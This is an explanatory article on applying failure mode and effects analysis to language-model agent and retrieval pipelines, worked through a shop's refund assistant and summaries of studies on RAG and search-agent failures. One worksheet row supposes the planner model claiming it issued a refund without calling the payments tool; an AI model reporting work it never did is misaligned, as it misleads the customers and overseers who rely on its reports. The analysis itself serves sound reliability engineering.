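# Interface failure analysis of language-model agent and tool-use pipelines

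## What are agent pipelines and failure mode and effects analysis?

An agent is a language model that chooses and takes actions in a loop, usually by calling software tools. An agent pipeline is a software system in which several parts, some of them language models, pass outputs to one another to complete a task. One part might search documents, another decide what to do, and another move money or write to a database. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a much older technique from reliability engineering. An engineer lists the ways each item in a system can go wrong, called failure modes, and traces how each one affects the whole system.

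FMEA developed around hardware, where parts mostly fail one at a time and in documented ways. Its usefulness for agent pipelines depends largely on where their failures begin. A failure can arise inside one part, at the connection between two working parts, or from the pipeline as a whole, with no single part or connection at fault.

### A shop's refund assistant

Suppose a shop lets software handle its refund requests. A customer writes that a £40 kettle leaks and asks for the money back. A search program called the retriever finds the passages in the shop's policy documents that best match the message. A language model called the planner uses the message and the passages to decide whether the shop owes a refund. If so, it calls the payments tool, ordinary software that sends money to the customer's card and returns a result. The planner then passes the case to the checker, a second language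 model, which either approves it or sends it back with an objection. The customer gets a reply only after the checker approves.

The planner is a full agent. The checker is a more limited one because it can only approve a case or return it, which it does each time the planner resubmits. Both models work from a shared context, a running text that holds the customer's message, the policy passages, the payment result and any objections so far. A wrong passage in that text reaches both models.

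An interface is a point where one part passes data, instructions or state to another. It includes the assumptions both parts make about that exchange. The refund assistant has six interfaces.

| Interface | What passes | An assumption both sides need to share |
|---|---|---|
| User to planner | The complaint and an order number | Whether "three weeks ago" means the purchase or the delivery |
| Retriever to planner | Policy passages | That the passages are current and leave out no exception |
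| Planner to payments tool | An order number and an amount | The unit and currency of the amount |
| Tool result to planner | A success or error message | Whether "success" means that the bank has paid or only that the request is in a queue |
| Planner to checker | The shared context and the decision | That the text holds everything relevant to the case |
| Checker to planner | An approval or an objection | Whether an objection is an order or a suggestion |

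A real deployment would have more of these (a query going to the retriever, a reply going to the customer, probably an order database), but six are enough to work with.

### Where FMEA comes from

Failure mode and effects analysis came out of American military reliability work in the 1940s. IEEE, in *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, dates the first formal document, a military procedure numbered MIL-P-1629, to 1949. Although that document supports the 1949 date, the Reliability Analysis Center, in *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), credited the American space agency with the invention, and Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that authors disagree about both the year and the organisation.

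Most later FMEA practice descends from the military standard MIL-STD-1629A, which the US Department of Defense published as *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). It explicitly excludes software. In 1994 the defense secretary told the department to rely on commercial practice instead of its own standards, and SAE, an engineering society, took over writing a successor. SAE's *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile Applications* (2001) covers software. NASA's guidance for its own engineers does too, applying the military procedure to software components instead of hardware.

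### How an analysis runs

The engineer first defines the system and draws a block diagram showing which part feeds which, then lists how each item could fail. The Department of Defense set a minimum list of failure conditions to consider for every item: it operates too early, fails to operate on time, operates intermittently, fails to stop, loses its output, or gives a degraded output.

The list of failure conditions works well for the payments tool, which can issue a refund before the planner has decided, fail to issue it, or issue it twice. The list is harder to apply to the planner, because "degraded output" has to cover misreading the policy, inventing a rule, and granting a refund because the customer sounded angry. These failures need separate rows because they have different causes and repairs, and the engineer can't tell from the list when to stop adding rows.

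Each failure mode gets a row in a worksheet. The columns vary a little between standards. Here is a typical set, with one row filled in for the refund assistant.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Payments tool |
| Failure mode | Pays the same refund twice |
| Cause | The bank's reply comes late, and the tool repeats the request |
| Local effect | Two payments leave for one order |
| System effect | The shop loses £40 |
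| Detection | The checker can spot two transaction numbers, but only after the money has gone |
| Action | Give each refund a unique number, so that the bank rejects a repeat |

A failure's local effect is its effect on the item that fails, and its system effect is its effect on the whole system. Many worksheets add a level between them. FMEA is a bottom-up method because the engineer starts with the lowest-level parts and traces each failure upwards.

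The detection entry is the most useful one in this row because it shows that the checker runs too late to stop a bad payment. That is a design fault and has little to do with double payments in particular. Moving the check ahead of the payment is much easier on a diagram than in a running system. The Department of Defense made a similar point about its own contractors in 1980. It said the greatest criticism of the method was that it rarely improved designs, chiefly because engineers did the analysis late and in isolation.

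Next the engineer decides which rows matter most. The military scheme sorts failures into four severity categories, from catastrophic (death, or loss of the weapon system) down to minor (an unscheduled repair). The scheme that IEEE describes rates each row on severity (how bad the effect would be), occurrence (how likely the failure is) and detection (how hard the failure is to catch before it reaches the user). Each rating usually runs from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, and multiplying the three gives a risk priority number.

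The double payment might rate 5 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 4 for detection, while a refund paid to a stranger might rate 10, 2 and 3. Both products are 60, but few shopkeepers would consider the two failures equally serious. The car industry has since dropped the product. VDA QMC's *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, the 2019 joint handbook of the North American and German industries, replaces it with an "action priority". SAE calls the ranking of failure modes "substantially subjective" in any case.

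Where good data exist, engineers can do better than ratings. The Reliability Analysis Center gives a formula for the criticality of a failure mode:

C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the part's failure rate, α is the share of its failures that take this form, β is the probability that a failure of this form ends the mission, and t is the operating time. The guide's example is a transistor that fails 0.12345 times per million hours. Open circuits make up 9% of those failures, or about 0.011 per million hours. An engineer can look up such figures for a transistor, but the planner has no comparable constant because its error rate changes with the wording of the complaint and the rest of the context. The analysis of a pipeline therefore relies mostly on the ratings.

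### One failure at a time

In each row of the worksheet, the analyst assumes that one failure happens and everything else works. The Department of Defense required analysts to treat each failure as the only one in the system. SAE lists this assumption among its cautions and warns that a typical FMEA gives limited insight into several failures at once, or into hidden defects of timing and sequence. For those, it refers engineers to other methods, such as fault tree analysis, which starts from a system failure and works back to the combinations that could produce it. SaRS's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* states that FMEA can analyse only single point failures.

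The single-failure assumption is a default that engineers can relax, though doing so requires more analysis. The 1980 military standard includes two exceptions. If a failure cannot be detected, the analyst must also consider the effects of a second failure. If the system has a back-up, the analyst must also assume that the problem the back-up is meant to handle has occurred. Under NASA's sample ground rules, two failures together are credible for a catastrophic hazard, but three are not.

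A table of 30 failure modes has 30 rows, but analyzing combinations of failures means someone also has to consider 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Hardware engineers can usually skip the pairs because failures are rare. If two parts each fail once in 10,000 uses, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million uses.

Language-model components can fail together often enough to matter. Suppose a planner and a checker each get 5% of cases wrong, a hypothetical but plausible figure for a hard policy question. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in one case out of 400, or 25 times a month at 10,000 requests. But there is little reason to expect independence. The planner and the checker may be the same model under different instructions, and they share a context, so a passage that misleads one may well mislead the other. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause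 failure, and it could push the joint error rate from 0.25% up towards 5%.

The exception for undetectable failures would apply to much of an agent pipeline. A gauge can show that a hydraulic line has lost pressure, but when the planner misreads a policy, it produces a fluent, well-formed decision that looks like any other and triggers no alarm. An analyst who followed the 1980 rule faithfully would have to add a second failure to a large part of the worksheet, and the exception would in effect replace the default.

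Listing failures part by part works when each part has known failure modes, and engineers can take those for common hardware components from published lists. The method was already harder to apply to software. An FMEA of a software design is only valid if the running program does what the design documents describe, so SAE wants developers to use certified compilers, avoid language features that the standard does not fully specify, and turn off compiler optimisations unless they fully understand the effect. Few components seem further from those conditions than a language model with a page of English instructions.

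A list of parts also draws attention to the components and away from the connections between them. NASA tells its engineers that, according to some researchers, interfaces cause more identified problems than any other aspect of software development. It doesn't name the researchers, so the claim is weak evidence, though few programmers would find it surprising. SAE has a separate interface FMEA, in which the items analyzed are connections. Its hardware examples are failures of the connection itself, such as a grounded cable or low pressure in a hydraulic line, and its software version looks for corrupt message contents. But in a pipeline, a message can arrive complete and uncorrupted and still mean something different at the receiving end.

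### Component faults, interface mismatches and emergent failures

A component fault is a failure in which one part violates its own specification despite receiving correct inputs. Suppose the shop replaced a 14-day returns policy with a 30-day one in January and marked the old document as withdrawn. The retriever's specification is to return only current documents, but it returns the old one, and the planner rejects a customer's return request on day 20. The retriever needs the repair, because the planner correctly applied the policy it was given.

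In an interface mismatch, two parts each meet their own specification but are built on different assumptions about what passes between them. For example, the planner decides on a refund of £40 and sends the number 40 to a payments tool that counts in pence. The tool's schema, which formally describes the fields and types a message must have, requires a whole number in the amount field, so the message is valid. The tool pays out 40 pence and returns "success, 40", which the planner and the checker both interpret as £40. Each part would pass if tested alone.

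An emergent failure is a system failure in which each part and each exchange meets its own specification. The shop wants a member of staff to look at any refund above £100, and the planner's instructions contain that limit. A customer returns four £40 items from one order in four separate messages. Each time, the retriever finds the right passage, the planner correctly approves £40, the tool pays it, and the checker confirms that the case is in order. The shop has paid £160 on one order without a member of staff seeing it. A worksheet of parts would not list this failure, because no part failed.

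The last example is really a bad specification, since the limit should have applied to the order as a whole, and it shows that the three definitions depend heavily on the word "specification". The payments tool has a real specification, but the planner has only instructions that cover a small fraction of what customers will write, and a general expectation that it will be sensible. If the policy allows returns "within 30 days" and the planner counts from dispatch while the customer counts from delivery, an analyst could call that a component fault (the planner misread the policy) or an interface mismatch (the policy's author and the planner interpreted the phrase differently). Both answers are defensible, because no document settles what the planner should have done.

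This matters for anyone who counts failures of each kind, since two careful people can classify the same incident differently. The classification can also change when only the written specification changes. NASA advises engineers to write down every assumption they make during an analysis so that a colleague can challenge it. For the refund assistant, that could be a line in the planner's instructions saying that amounts are in pence. Once that line exists, a planner that sends 40 for a £40 refund has violated its own specification, so paying the customer 40 pence is now classified as a component fault.

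## How is an interface analysis of an agent pipeline carried out?

An interface analysis uses the same worksheet as any other FMEA, except that each row describes how an exchange between two parts can fail. Engineers of aircraft and spacecraft software have worked this way for decades. Most of their procedure carries over to an agent pipeline, but their handbooks cover conventional programs, so the lists of failure modes have to be extended.

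### What the handbooks list

SAE places interface FMEA between an early analysis of a system's functions and a late analysis of its finished parts. Engineers can begin once they know which subsystems connect, before anyone has designed those subsystems in detail. SAE directs them especially to connections between subsystems designed by separate groups. Agent pipelines have many such connections. For example, the shop might rent the planner's model from one company and the payments tool from another, without being able to see how either works inside.

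SAE lists four failure modes for a software interface. The interface can fail to update a value, update only part of it, update it at the wrong time (early, late, or when no update should have happened), or deliver a wrong value or message.

NASA sorts failures into two tables. The data table covers data that is out of range, missing, out of sequence, overwritten or wrong. The event table covers events that end abnormally, fail to happen, follow incorrect logic, or happen at the wrong time or in the wrong order. NASA also gives a looser list of things to look for, including a command that is illegal in the program's current state and the same item of data arriving twice in quick succession.

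The European list is shorter. It comes from *Software dependability and safety* (2017), a handbook by ECSS, the body through which Europe's space agencies and industry agree on common standards. Under the handbook, analysts should consider at least three events: a function does not happen, happens wrongly (which includes supplying wrong or empty data), or happens at the wrong time. The analysis has to cover any data that reaches the software from outside.

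*Safety Analysis of Requirements for a Product Family* (Lutz, Helmer and colleagues, 1998) applied data and event tables like NASA's to the requirements for a family of cockpit displays. It identified nine possible hazardous situations and treated three as particularly serious, including a display that shows the autopilot as off while it is engaged. The system was still at the requirements stage, when a repair can be as simple as adding a sentence to a document.

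### Six failure modes for a pipeline

The handbooks' lists overlap heavily. Five of the six modes below come from them.

| Failure mode | Meaning | Handbook precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The message, or a field in it, never arrives | SAE: value not updated; NASA: missing data; ECSS: function not performed |
| Malformed | The message arrives but breaks the schema | SAE: incomplete update; NASA: out-of-range data, illegal command |
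| Wrong | The message fits the schema but its content is false | All three |
| Late or stale | The message arrives too late, or describes a situation that has since changed | All three, as wrong timing |
| Duplicated | The same message arrives more than once | NASA: same data received twice |
| Read differently | The message is well formed and correct as the sender means it, but the receiver takes it to mean something else | None |

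The boundaries between these categories are partly a matter of convenience. An out-of-range amount is malformed if the schema sets a limit and merely wrong otherwise. Duplication could go under wrong timing, since the second message should not have arrived. Lecture slides from the University of Bremen list "same value sent twice in series" under "commission", which covers output that a perfect system would not have produced. Duplication is worth a separate row in a pipeline analysis because an agent that receives an error may well repeat the call.

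"Read differently" is an addition for pipelines that pass natural language. An engineer who stretched "wrong value" to cover misreadings would look for the fault in the wrong place, because a wrong value usually indicates a component fault in the sender, whereas a misreading is an interface mismatch.

Conventional software has the same problem with units and dates, but programmers can mostly solve it by agreeing on a format. That is harder with an instruction such as "refund the customer for the damaged item". It doesn't specify whether to refund the postage, and the omission is easy to miss.

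### From a diagram to a worksheet

The analyst first draws the data flow, with a box for each part and a separate arrow for each direction. The planner calls the payments tool and the tool returns a result, so two arrows connect them. SAE describes a convention for labelling an interface by its two ends, down to the individual pin on each connector. In an agent pipeline, an equivalent label would be "planner, refund call, amount field, to payments tool".

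The shared context makes the interfaces harder to draw. ECSS tells analysts of data-driven systems to look closely at data that could make several functions fail together, such as a common database. The drawing of the refund assistant should therefore show the policy passages as an input to both the planner and the checker, even though the retriever sends nothing directly to the checker.

Next, the analyst lists in two columns what each side of every interface assumes. SAE makes the owner of each subsystem responsible for assessing its inputs, and the system integrator responsible for combining the assessments. The payments tool's column should be easy to fill, since its developers can consult the code. The planner's column takes more work because nobody programmed its conventions. The analyst must read its instructions and then check traces, the recorded messages and tool calls of past runs,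 to find out what it actually sends.

The analyst then applies all six failure modes to all six interfaces, which gives 36 rows. Even combinations that seem silly are worth including, because NASA warns that developers will say something "can't happen" and asks analysts to separate impossible failures from unlikely ones. Some rows will stay empty. For example, a customer's complaint cannot be malformed because it has no schema, and the analyst records that. Other rows will need splitting. A refund call can carry a wrong amount or a wrong order number, and the two have different repairs.

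Thirty-six rows are manageable, but the count grows quickly with the number of connections. Ten agents that can all message one another have 90 one-way interfaces, or 540 rows. SAE acknowledges that software FMEA is labour-intensive and suggests limiting it to the elements that matter most for safety, revenue or another important criterion. The shop's analysis therefore starts with the interfaces that can move money.

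For each row, the analyst traces the failure forwards until it either stops or reaches the customer or the shop's bank account. Ending the trace earlier would miss many of the failure's effects. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a manual analysis of 385 faults from 40 widely used code repositories, found that failures rarely stay within one component.

The supplier of a single part often cannot complete this trace. Under ECSS, the supplier then writes "Propagates through interfaces" as the final effect, and whoever analyses the whole system takes over the row. For example, a payments company can record that its tool returns "success" when a refund enters a queue, but only the shop knows that the planner will then tell the customer the money has arrived.

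The last columns record how anyone would notice the failure and what the shop should change. ECSS calls for the observable symptoms of each failure and, where the system offers no way to observe it, a remark or recommendation. Lutz and colleagues gave their experts a simpler format, a list of "what if" and "handled by" pairs. In one pair, the "what if" is that data arrive faster than the software can accept them, and the "handled by" is that the software ignores the excess. The experts could quickly confirm or correct each answer. That format would suit the shop, because the person who knows what happens after a double refund probably works in accounts and has never seen an FMEA.

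### The planner's call to the payments tool

The planner's refund call contains an order number and an amount. Suppose the tool's schema requires both fields and accepts only a whole number as the amount. The table below lists four assumptions on which the two sides differ. A real table would also list many assumptions on which they agree.

| Subject | Planner's assumption | Payments tool's assumption |
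|---|---|---|
| Unit | 40 means £40 | 40 means 40 pence |
| Price | The tool will refuse a refund larger than the item's price | The caller has already checked the amount |
| Repeated call | A second call after an error replaces the first | Every call is a new refund |
| Order status | Nothing has changed since the case opened | The caller has current information |

The analyst has found four problems before applying any failure modes. The worksheet adds how each problem would affect the shop, as well as failures unrelated to differing assumptions. All six rows concern the £40 kettle.

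| Failure mode | Example | Effect on the tool | Effect on the system | Detection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The planner writes that it has issued the refund but never calls the tool | None | The customer receives a promise and no money | The context contains no payment result, if the checker looks for one | Ordinary code blocks the reply until a payment result exists |
| Malformed | The planner sends "£40.00" as text | The tool rejects the call | The refund is late, or never happens if the planner gives up | Immediate, through the schema | The error message states the required format; a second failure sends the case to staff |
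| Wrong | The planner sends the £95 total of the order | The tool pays £95 | The shop loses £55 | The checker can compare the amount with the complaint, but only after payment | The tool looks up the item's price and refuses a larger refund |
| Late or stale | Staff refund the kettle by phone while the case is open, and the planner then sends its own request | The tool pays £40 | The customer receives £80 | Nothing in the context; the shop's accounts show two refunds | The tool checks the refund status immediately before paying |
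| Duplicated | The tool responds slowly, and the planner calls again after a timeout error | The tool pays £40 twice | The customer receives £80 | Two transaction numbers in the context, after payment | The refund gets a unique number before the first call and keeps it on every retry |
| Read differently | The planner sends 40, meaning pounds | The tool pays 40 pence | The customer is £39.60 short, and the reply says £40 | None in the pipeline, because "success, 40" fits both readings | The field's name includes the unit, and the result states "£0.40" |

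The schema catches only the malformed call. In the missing case there is no message to check, and in the other four the tool receives a valid one. Strict schemas are still worth having because they make malformed calls obvious and easy to handle, but they don't catch most of the failures in this worksheet.

The stale and duplicated requests both end with the customer receiving £80, and SAE groups failure modes with identical consequences. These two still need separate repairs. A status check catches the stale request, but if the planner's second call arrives before the tool has recorded the first payment, the status is still "not refunded" and the tool pays again.

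Giving each refund a unique number was also the proposed repair when the tool itself repeated a request to the bank. Here, that repair fails if the tool creates a new number for every call. The planner calls the tool twice, the bank receives two different numbers, and both payments go through. To prevent this, the number has to exist before the planner's first call.

A repair can also introduce a new failure, and NASA tells analysts to check for that. If the shop builds the refund's number from the order number alone, and a customer returns a second item from the same order, the bank will reject the legitimate second refund as a repeat. Including the item in the number fixes this, except when a customer buys two of the same item and returns them separately.

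The severity of a misreading also depends on its direction. If the planner sends 40, meaning pounds, and the tool reads it as pence, the customer receives 40p instead of £40 and is annoyed, but the error is quickly corrected. If the planner sends 4,000, meaning pence, and the tool reads it as pounds, the customer receives £4,000. Both errors belong in the same row of the 36, but they should not have the same severity.

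ECSS also distinguishes transient errors, which do not recur after a restart, from permanent ones, and calls for a separate analysis of each. This distinction is useful for language models. The planner might send £95 once and £40 on the next attempt, or it might misread the same policy clause every time. Retrying can help with an occasional error, but not with a repeated misreading.

### Rating the rows

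An ordinary FMEA would now rate each row for severity, occurrence and detection. For the payments tool, severity is the easiest rating to defend because it depends mainly on what the tool can do. If the tool cannot pay more than £100 per call, that limits the loss per call whichever model calls it.

Occurrence is much less stable because it changes with the prompt and the model version. Suppose the shop runs 200 old complaints through the pipeline and finds no wrong amounts. At 95% confidence, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 150 wrong amounts in 10,000 refund calls. Even this loose bound applies only to the prompt, model and mix of complaints tested.

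Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that reliability evidence expires when the model, the document collection or the tools change. They want engineers to retest the affected parts after any such change, including a change of prompt. A team that edits its prompts every week would have to do a lot of retesting, and the occurrence ratings in a worksheet will usually predate the current pipeline.

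ECSS avoids the difficulty by leaving out probability and classifying software failures by severity alone. It also advises against using mathematical models of software reliability to show that a system meets its targets, because the models' assumptions do not hold for most custom software. Classifying by severity alone seems a sensible default for a pipeline too, at least until someone has measured a failure rate for the current version.

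Detection is hard to rate for a different reason, which is that wrong output can read as fluently as correct output. A malformed amount might rate 1 out of 10 because the tool rejects it at once, while the amount read in the wrong unit might rate 9 or 10 because the call, the result and the reply all look normal. A checker model could lower the rating, but the size of the effect has to be tested and also depends on the checker's prompt and version.

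A plain description of when a failure becomes visible may be more useful than a number. A failure can become visible before payment, after payment, or only when someone outside the pipeline notices it. The malformed call is visible before payment, and the duplicated call is visible after it. The stale and misread requests are found only if an accountant or a customer notices them.

Published ratings of agent failures don't offer a firmer basis. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) bases severity on the scope of the harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy, and whether anyone can detect the failure before harm occurs. It describes the resulting ratings as its authors' illustrative judgements. Because these severity ratings already include detectability, multiplying them by a separate detection rating would count detectability twice.

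Language models can rate far more traces than people could read, though the score is then another model's judgement. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, have a model read each trace and score the severity of every error from 0 to 10. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, reviewed tools that use AI to write FMEAs. They list inconsistent estimates of severity, occurrence and detection among the limitations of language models, and say that people need to validate the results. Human ratings are also inexact, and NASA calls its own rankings a "professional best guess".

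### Published FMEAs of AI agents

Two papers from 2026 explicitly adapt FMEA to AI agents, in very different ways. The September paper by Pan and colleagues presents AI-FMEA, a general table of twelve failure modes, from data drift to unsafe actions, with typical causes, detection signals and controls for each. It also assigns each mode to one or more of four levels: technical components, the agent's operating loop, its conduct, and the network of agents and its governance.

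Two of the twelve rows deal mainly with interfaces. For tool failures, Pan and colleagues list timeouts and changed interfaces as causes, and longer runs and spikes in tool errors as signals. For information lost between agents, they blame summaries and free-form messages, and recommend structured messages, excerpts from the sources, and fewer handoffs. The recommendations are reasonable, but the tool-failure signals would miss much of what the refund worksheet covers, such as a refund of 40 pence, which returns "success" and doesn't lengthen the run.

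The table has no column for effects and no ratings of severity, occurrence or detection, so it is closer to a checklist than to a completed FMEA. SAE recommends keeping libraries of common failure modes for reuse, and the table could serve as one. SAE also warns that analysts who rely on a library too automatically can overlook new failures, and that the same part can fail differently in different jobs, such as a motor used as a starter in one machine and as a winch in another. The same is probably true of a language model that summarises documents in one pipeline and issues refunds in another.

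The paper's three case studies cover 479 occasions on which driverless cars left autonomous mode on California roads, a laboratory test of a classifier, and a simulation of how perception errors spread. None of them tests the table or involves a language-model agent. Pan and colleagues present their work as a perspective paper and say that applying the same methods to tool-using agents would require additional records.

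In the June paper, *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) studied a working but early-stage pipeline for a type of audit that looks for liabilities missing from a company's accounts. They generated 120 bundles of ten synthetic financial documents, each bundle for a different fictional company, and planted a single error in each of 100 bundles. They also ran the pipeline on a clean version of each of those 100 bundles, for a total of 220 runs.

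The system had two known defects, both at interfaces. One stage identified the type of each document but did not pass it on, so the next stage read every document as an invoice. Another stage was meant to compare documents with one another but received no other documents. Both defects count as missing data in the six-mode list. Anyone filling in an interface worksheet would have had to consider what happens when the document type does not arrive. But the researchers knew about both defects in advance, so the experiment cannot show that an FMEA would have found them.

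The system detected none of the planted errors, reporting no findings for any document and passing every comparison. The researchers' monitors around it produced 10,453 findings, but the pattern was the same for clean bundles and bundles with errors. The two interface defects had hidden everything the monitors might have shown about individual errors.

Boston and colleagues used FMEA to sort these findings after the event. They adapted four severity levels from a military safety standard and set fixed rules for routing each level. Under these rules, 243 findings went to people and the other 10,210 went to automated tracking, which they describe as a 43-fold reduction in human review. However, 220 of the 243 came from a flaw in the simulator, which counted hidden Mac system files as documents and so expected 20 documents instead of 10. The researchers disclose this and calculate that the reduction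 would be 445-fold without the monitor that produced those 220 findings.

The severity ratings look less convincing than the reduction. The monitor that reacted to the invoice error produced 10,057 findings, about 46 per run, all rated "marginal", so under the rules they went to automated tracking with no human review. This defect helped make the system useless, yet it was rated lower than a miscount of files. Because findings were rated one at a time, the ratings didn't reflect the severity of their shared cause, though each finding may well have been marginal by itself.

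The monitors were still informative because nearly identical output on every run pointed to a fixed defect in the pipeline, which is how Boston and colleagues interpreted it. They also acknowledge that they tested one system with two defects, and that the routing used only severity, not the probability and exposure ratings in their full method.

Neither paper checks a list of predicted failures against the failures that later occur, though SAE treats such a check as part of the method. During testing, engineers verify that failures have the predicted effects, that the planned workarounds reduce those effects, and that the monitors identify the right unit. They then update the analysis with field data for as long as the product is in use.

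The shop could do a basic version of this with its own records. It would date and freeze the 36 rows, collect the failures from the next few months of traces and customer complaints, and count how many had a row and how many of those had the predicted effect. The failures without a row would be the most useful, because they would show which interface or failure mode the analyst had left out. If the shop replaced the planner's model halfway through, it would have to restart the count.

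## What goes wrong between retrieval and the model?

The refund assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the retriever supplies passages to the planner. The planner decides each case as if those passages were the whole policy. Several steps lie between the customer's message and the planner's prompt, and any of them can fail.

### From the customer's message to the prompt

The work starts before any customer writes. An indexing program splits each policy document into chunks, and an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. When a message arrives, the pipeline turns it into a search query and converts that into a vector too. The retriever then scores each chunk by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

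similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the query's vector and d is the chunk's. The retriever returns the k highest-scoring chunks, where the engineers choose k. Many pipelines add a reranker, a model that compares each chunk with the query again and reorders the chunks. The pipeline then pastes as many of the top chunks into the prompt as will fit.

The formula only measures how alike two texts are. A passage can score highly and still be out of date, incomplete or about a different product.

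| Step | What the retrieval side assumes | What the planner assumes | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query wording | The query resembles the policy's language | The search covered the customer's problem | "It drips" scores poorly against a clause on defective goods |
| Index | Each chunk makes sense alone | A passage includes its own conditions | One chunk says "these items", and the list of items is in the chunk before |
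| Ranking | The most similar chunks hold the answer | The top passage is the rule that governs the case | A general page on returns outranks the clause on kettles |
| Cutting to length | Anything below the cut is dispensable | Nothing relevant is missing | The exception for sale items ranks sixth, and the pipeline keeps five |
| Placing in the prompt | The planner will use a passage wherever it sits | The important passages stand out | The exception follows four near-identical paragraphs |
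| Use | The planner will judge whether a passage applies | The passages are current and apply to this order | The planner follows a withdrawn rule |

A retriever can miss an indexed chunk that contains the answer if the chunk doesn't name its subject. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The chunk with the answer said that "the country" faces the Pacific, where 60% of the world's typhoons form. It never named the Philippines, so the retriever scored it low and returned a vaguer passage.

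### Where the answer gets lost

Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) published an early list of RAG failures in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*. They had built three systems: an assistant for researchers reviewing papers, a tutor for university students, and a biomedical question-answerer that they tested with GPT-4 on 1,000 questions. Their seven failure points fit into four cases.

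| Case | Failure points in Barnett and colleagues | Usual classification |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is not in the collection | Missing content | Interface mismatch |
| It is in the collection, but the retriever does not return it | Answer ranked too low | Component fault or mismatch, depending on the query |
| The retriever returns it, but the pipeline cuts or buries it | Not in the context | Interface mismatch |
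| It is in the prompt, but the model ignores or misreads it | Not extracted; wrong format; wrong level of detail; incomplete answer | Component fault in the model |

If the shop never wrote a rule on a subject, the gap in the collection is nobody's error. It becomes a failure because a simple top-k retriever always returns k chunks, however poor the match, and the planner treats the returned chunks as relevant. When a passage exists but isn't returned, the retriever is at fault if the query was reasonable. But if the planner wrote a query suited to a web search engine and the retriever needs the policy's vocabulary, both may be working as designed.

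Burying is a borderline case. A passage can reach the prompt but have little effect because contradictory or irrelevant text surrounds it. Barnett and colleagues count this as a failure to extract the answer, but an analyst could equally blame the pipeline for sending so much text.

### How often each case occurs

Barnett and colleagues did not report how often the problems on their list occurred. Leung and colleagues later built a pipeline with chunking, retrieval, reranking and generation, ran it on questions from fields such as finance, law and medicine, and labelled 377 wrong answers by hand. They attributed 77 errors to chunking, 161 to retrieval, 46 to reranking and 93 to generation, so about three quarters were attributed to steps before generation.

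Annotators labelled each failure by the earliest stage that went wrong, which pushes the count toward earlier stages. If the retriever missed a passage and the model then invented an answer, they attributed the failure to the retriever. The taxonomy also excludes faults in the document collection, so it gives little information about missing or outdated documents.

Leung and colleagues then tried to reduce these errors by splitting documents at sentence boundaries and passing more chunks to the model. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534 on a set of 3,108 questions. They used an automatic classifier to count errors by stage, but it agreed with the human labels only 57.8% of the time, so the breakdown is rough. Chunking errors fell from 239 to 88 and retrieval errors from 262 to 130, while errors by the model rose from 272 to 288. Some failures had probably moved from the earlier stages to the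 model, since it can only misread a passage that it receives.

An agent can search again when the first results look poor, but in many failed runs it never finds a document that contains the answer. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) tested six open-weight models (gpt-oss-120b, Tongyi DeepResearch, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1) on 830 difficult questions. Each model searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, in which people had already marked the ones that contained the answers. No marked document ever appeared in the search results in 48.0% of Kimi K2.6's failures, and in 51.6% to 64.1% of failures for the other five models.

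Accuracy depended heavily on retrieving an answer document. On 366 questions where some agents retrieved one and others did not, those that did were right 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%.

All six agents used the same retriever, yet the average share of answer documents they found ranged from 52.0% to 78.7%. Liu and Zhu attribute the difference to how the agents worded their queries. The number of searches doesn't explain it, because gpt-oss-120b searched the most and found the least. Tongyi DeepResearch also had an interface mismatch. It sent its queries as a list, but the search tool accepted only a single string, so about one search in nine never reached the retriever.

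Rewording a search query has limits too. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), agents looked for the papers that had inspired a piece of research. The retriever's top 100 results contained 70% of those papers. The agents found almost none of the rest and dropped many of the papers they did find. Agents can have the same difficulty with their own stored notes. *MemAudit* (2026) found cases where evidence was in an agent's memory but the agent's normal search did not return it.

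*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that most failures are not retrieval failures, which seems to contradict Liu and Zhu. The team examined 1,243 failed runs by eight open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, and attributed only 22.8% to evidence that the agent never retrieved. More often, the agent settled on a wrong candidate too early or accepted one that did not meet a condition in the question.

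Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Liu and Zhu checked whether an answer document ever appeared. Liang and colleagues labeled each run only by its earliest decisive error, so an agent that fixed on a wrong candidate and therefore never found the right page counts as mishandling candidates. They also kept only runs in which an annotator could prove the error from the trace, and missing evidence is probably harder to prove. In their data, the correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in just 25.0% of failures. Some of the other runs must have held the evidence in different words, but the figure is fairly consistent with Liu and Zhu's results.

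An agent can also fail to read the right pages after a search finds them. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes a run in which three of the four right pages appeared in the results, but the agent instead opened sections of a list of the world's largest mosques and named the wrong mosque.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) measured how often models search the web without opening a page, using 225 facts that had changed after the models' training. With its normal web search, GPT-5.6 Luna opened no page in 53.6% of the runs where it searched, relying instead on the short extracts in the results list. On 8 August 2026, it confirmed that Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal, citing PayPal's own site, five months after his successor had started.

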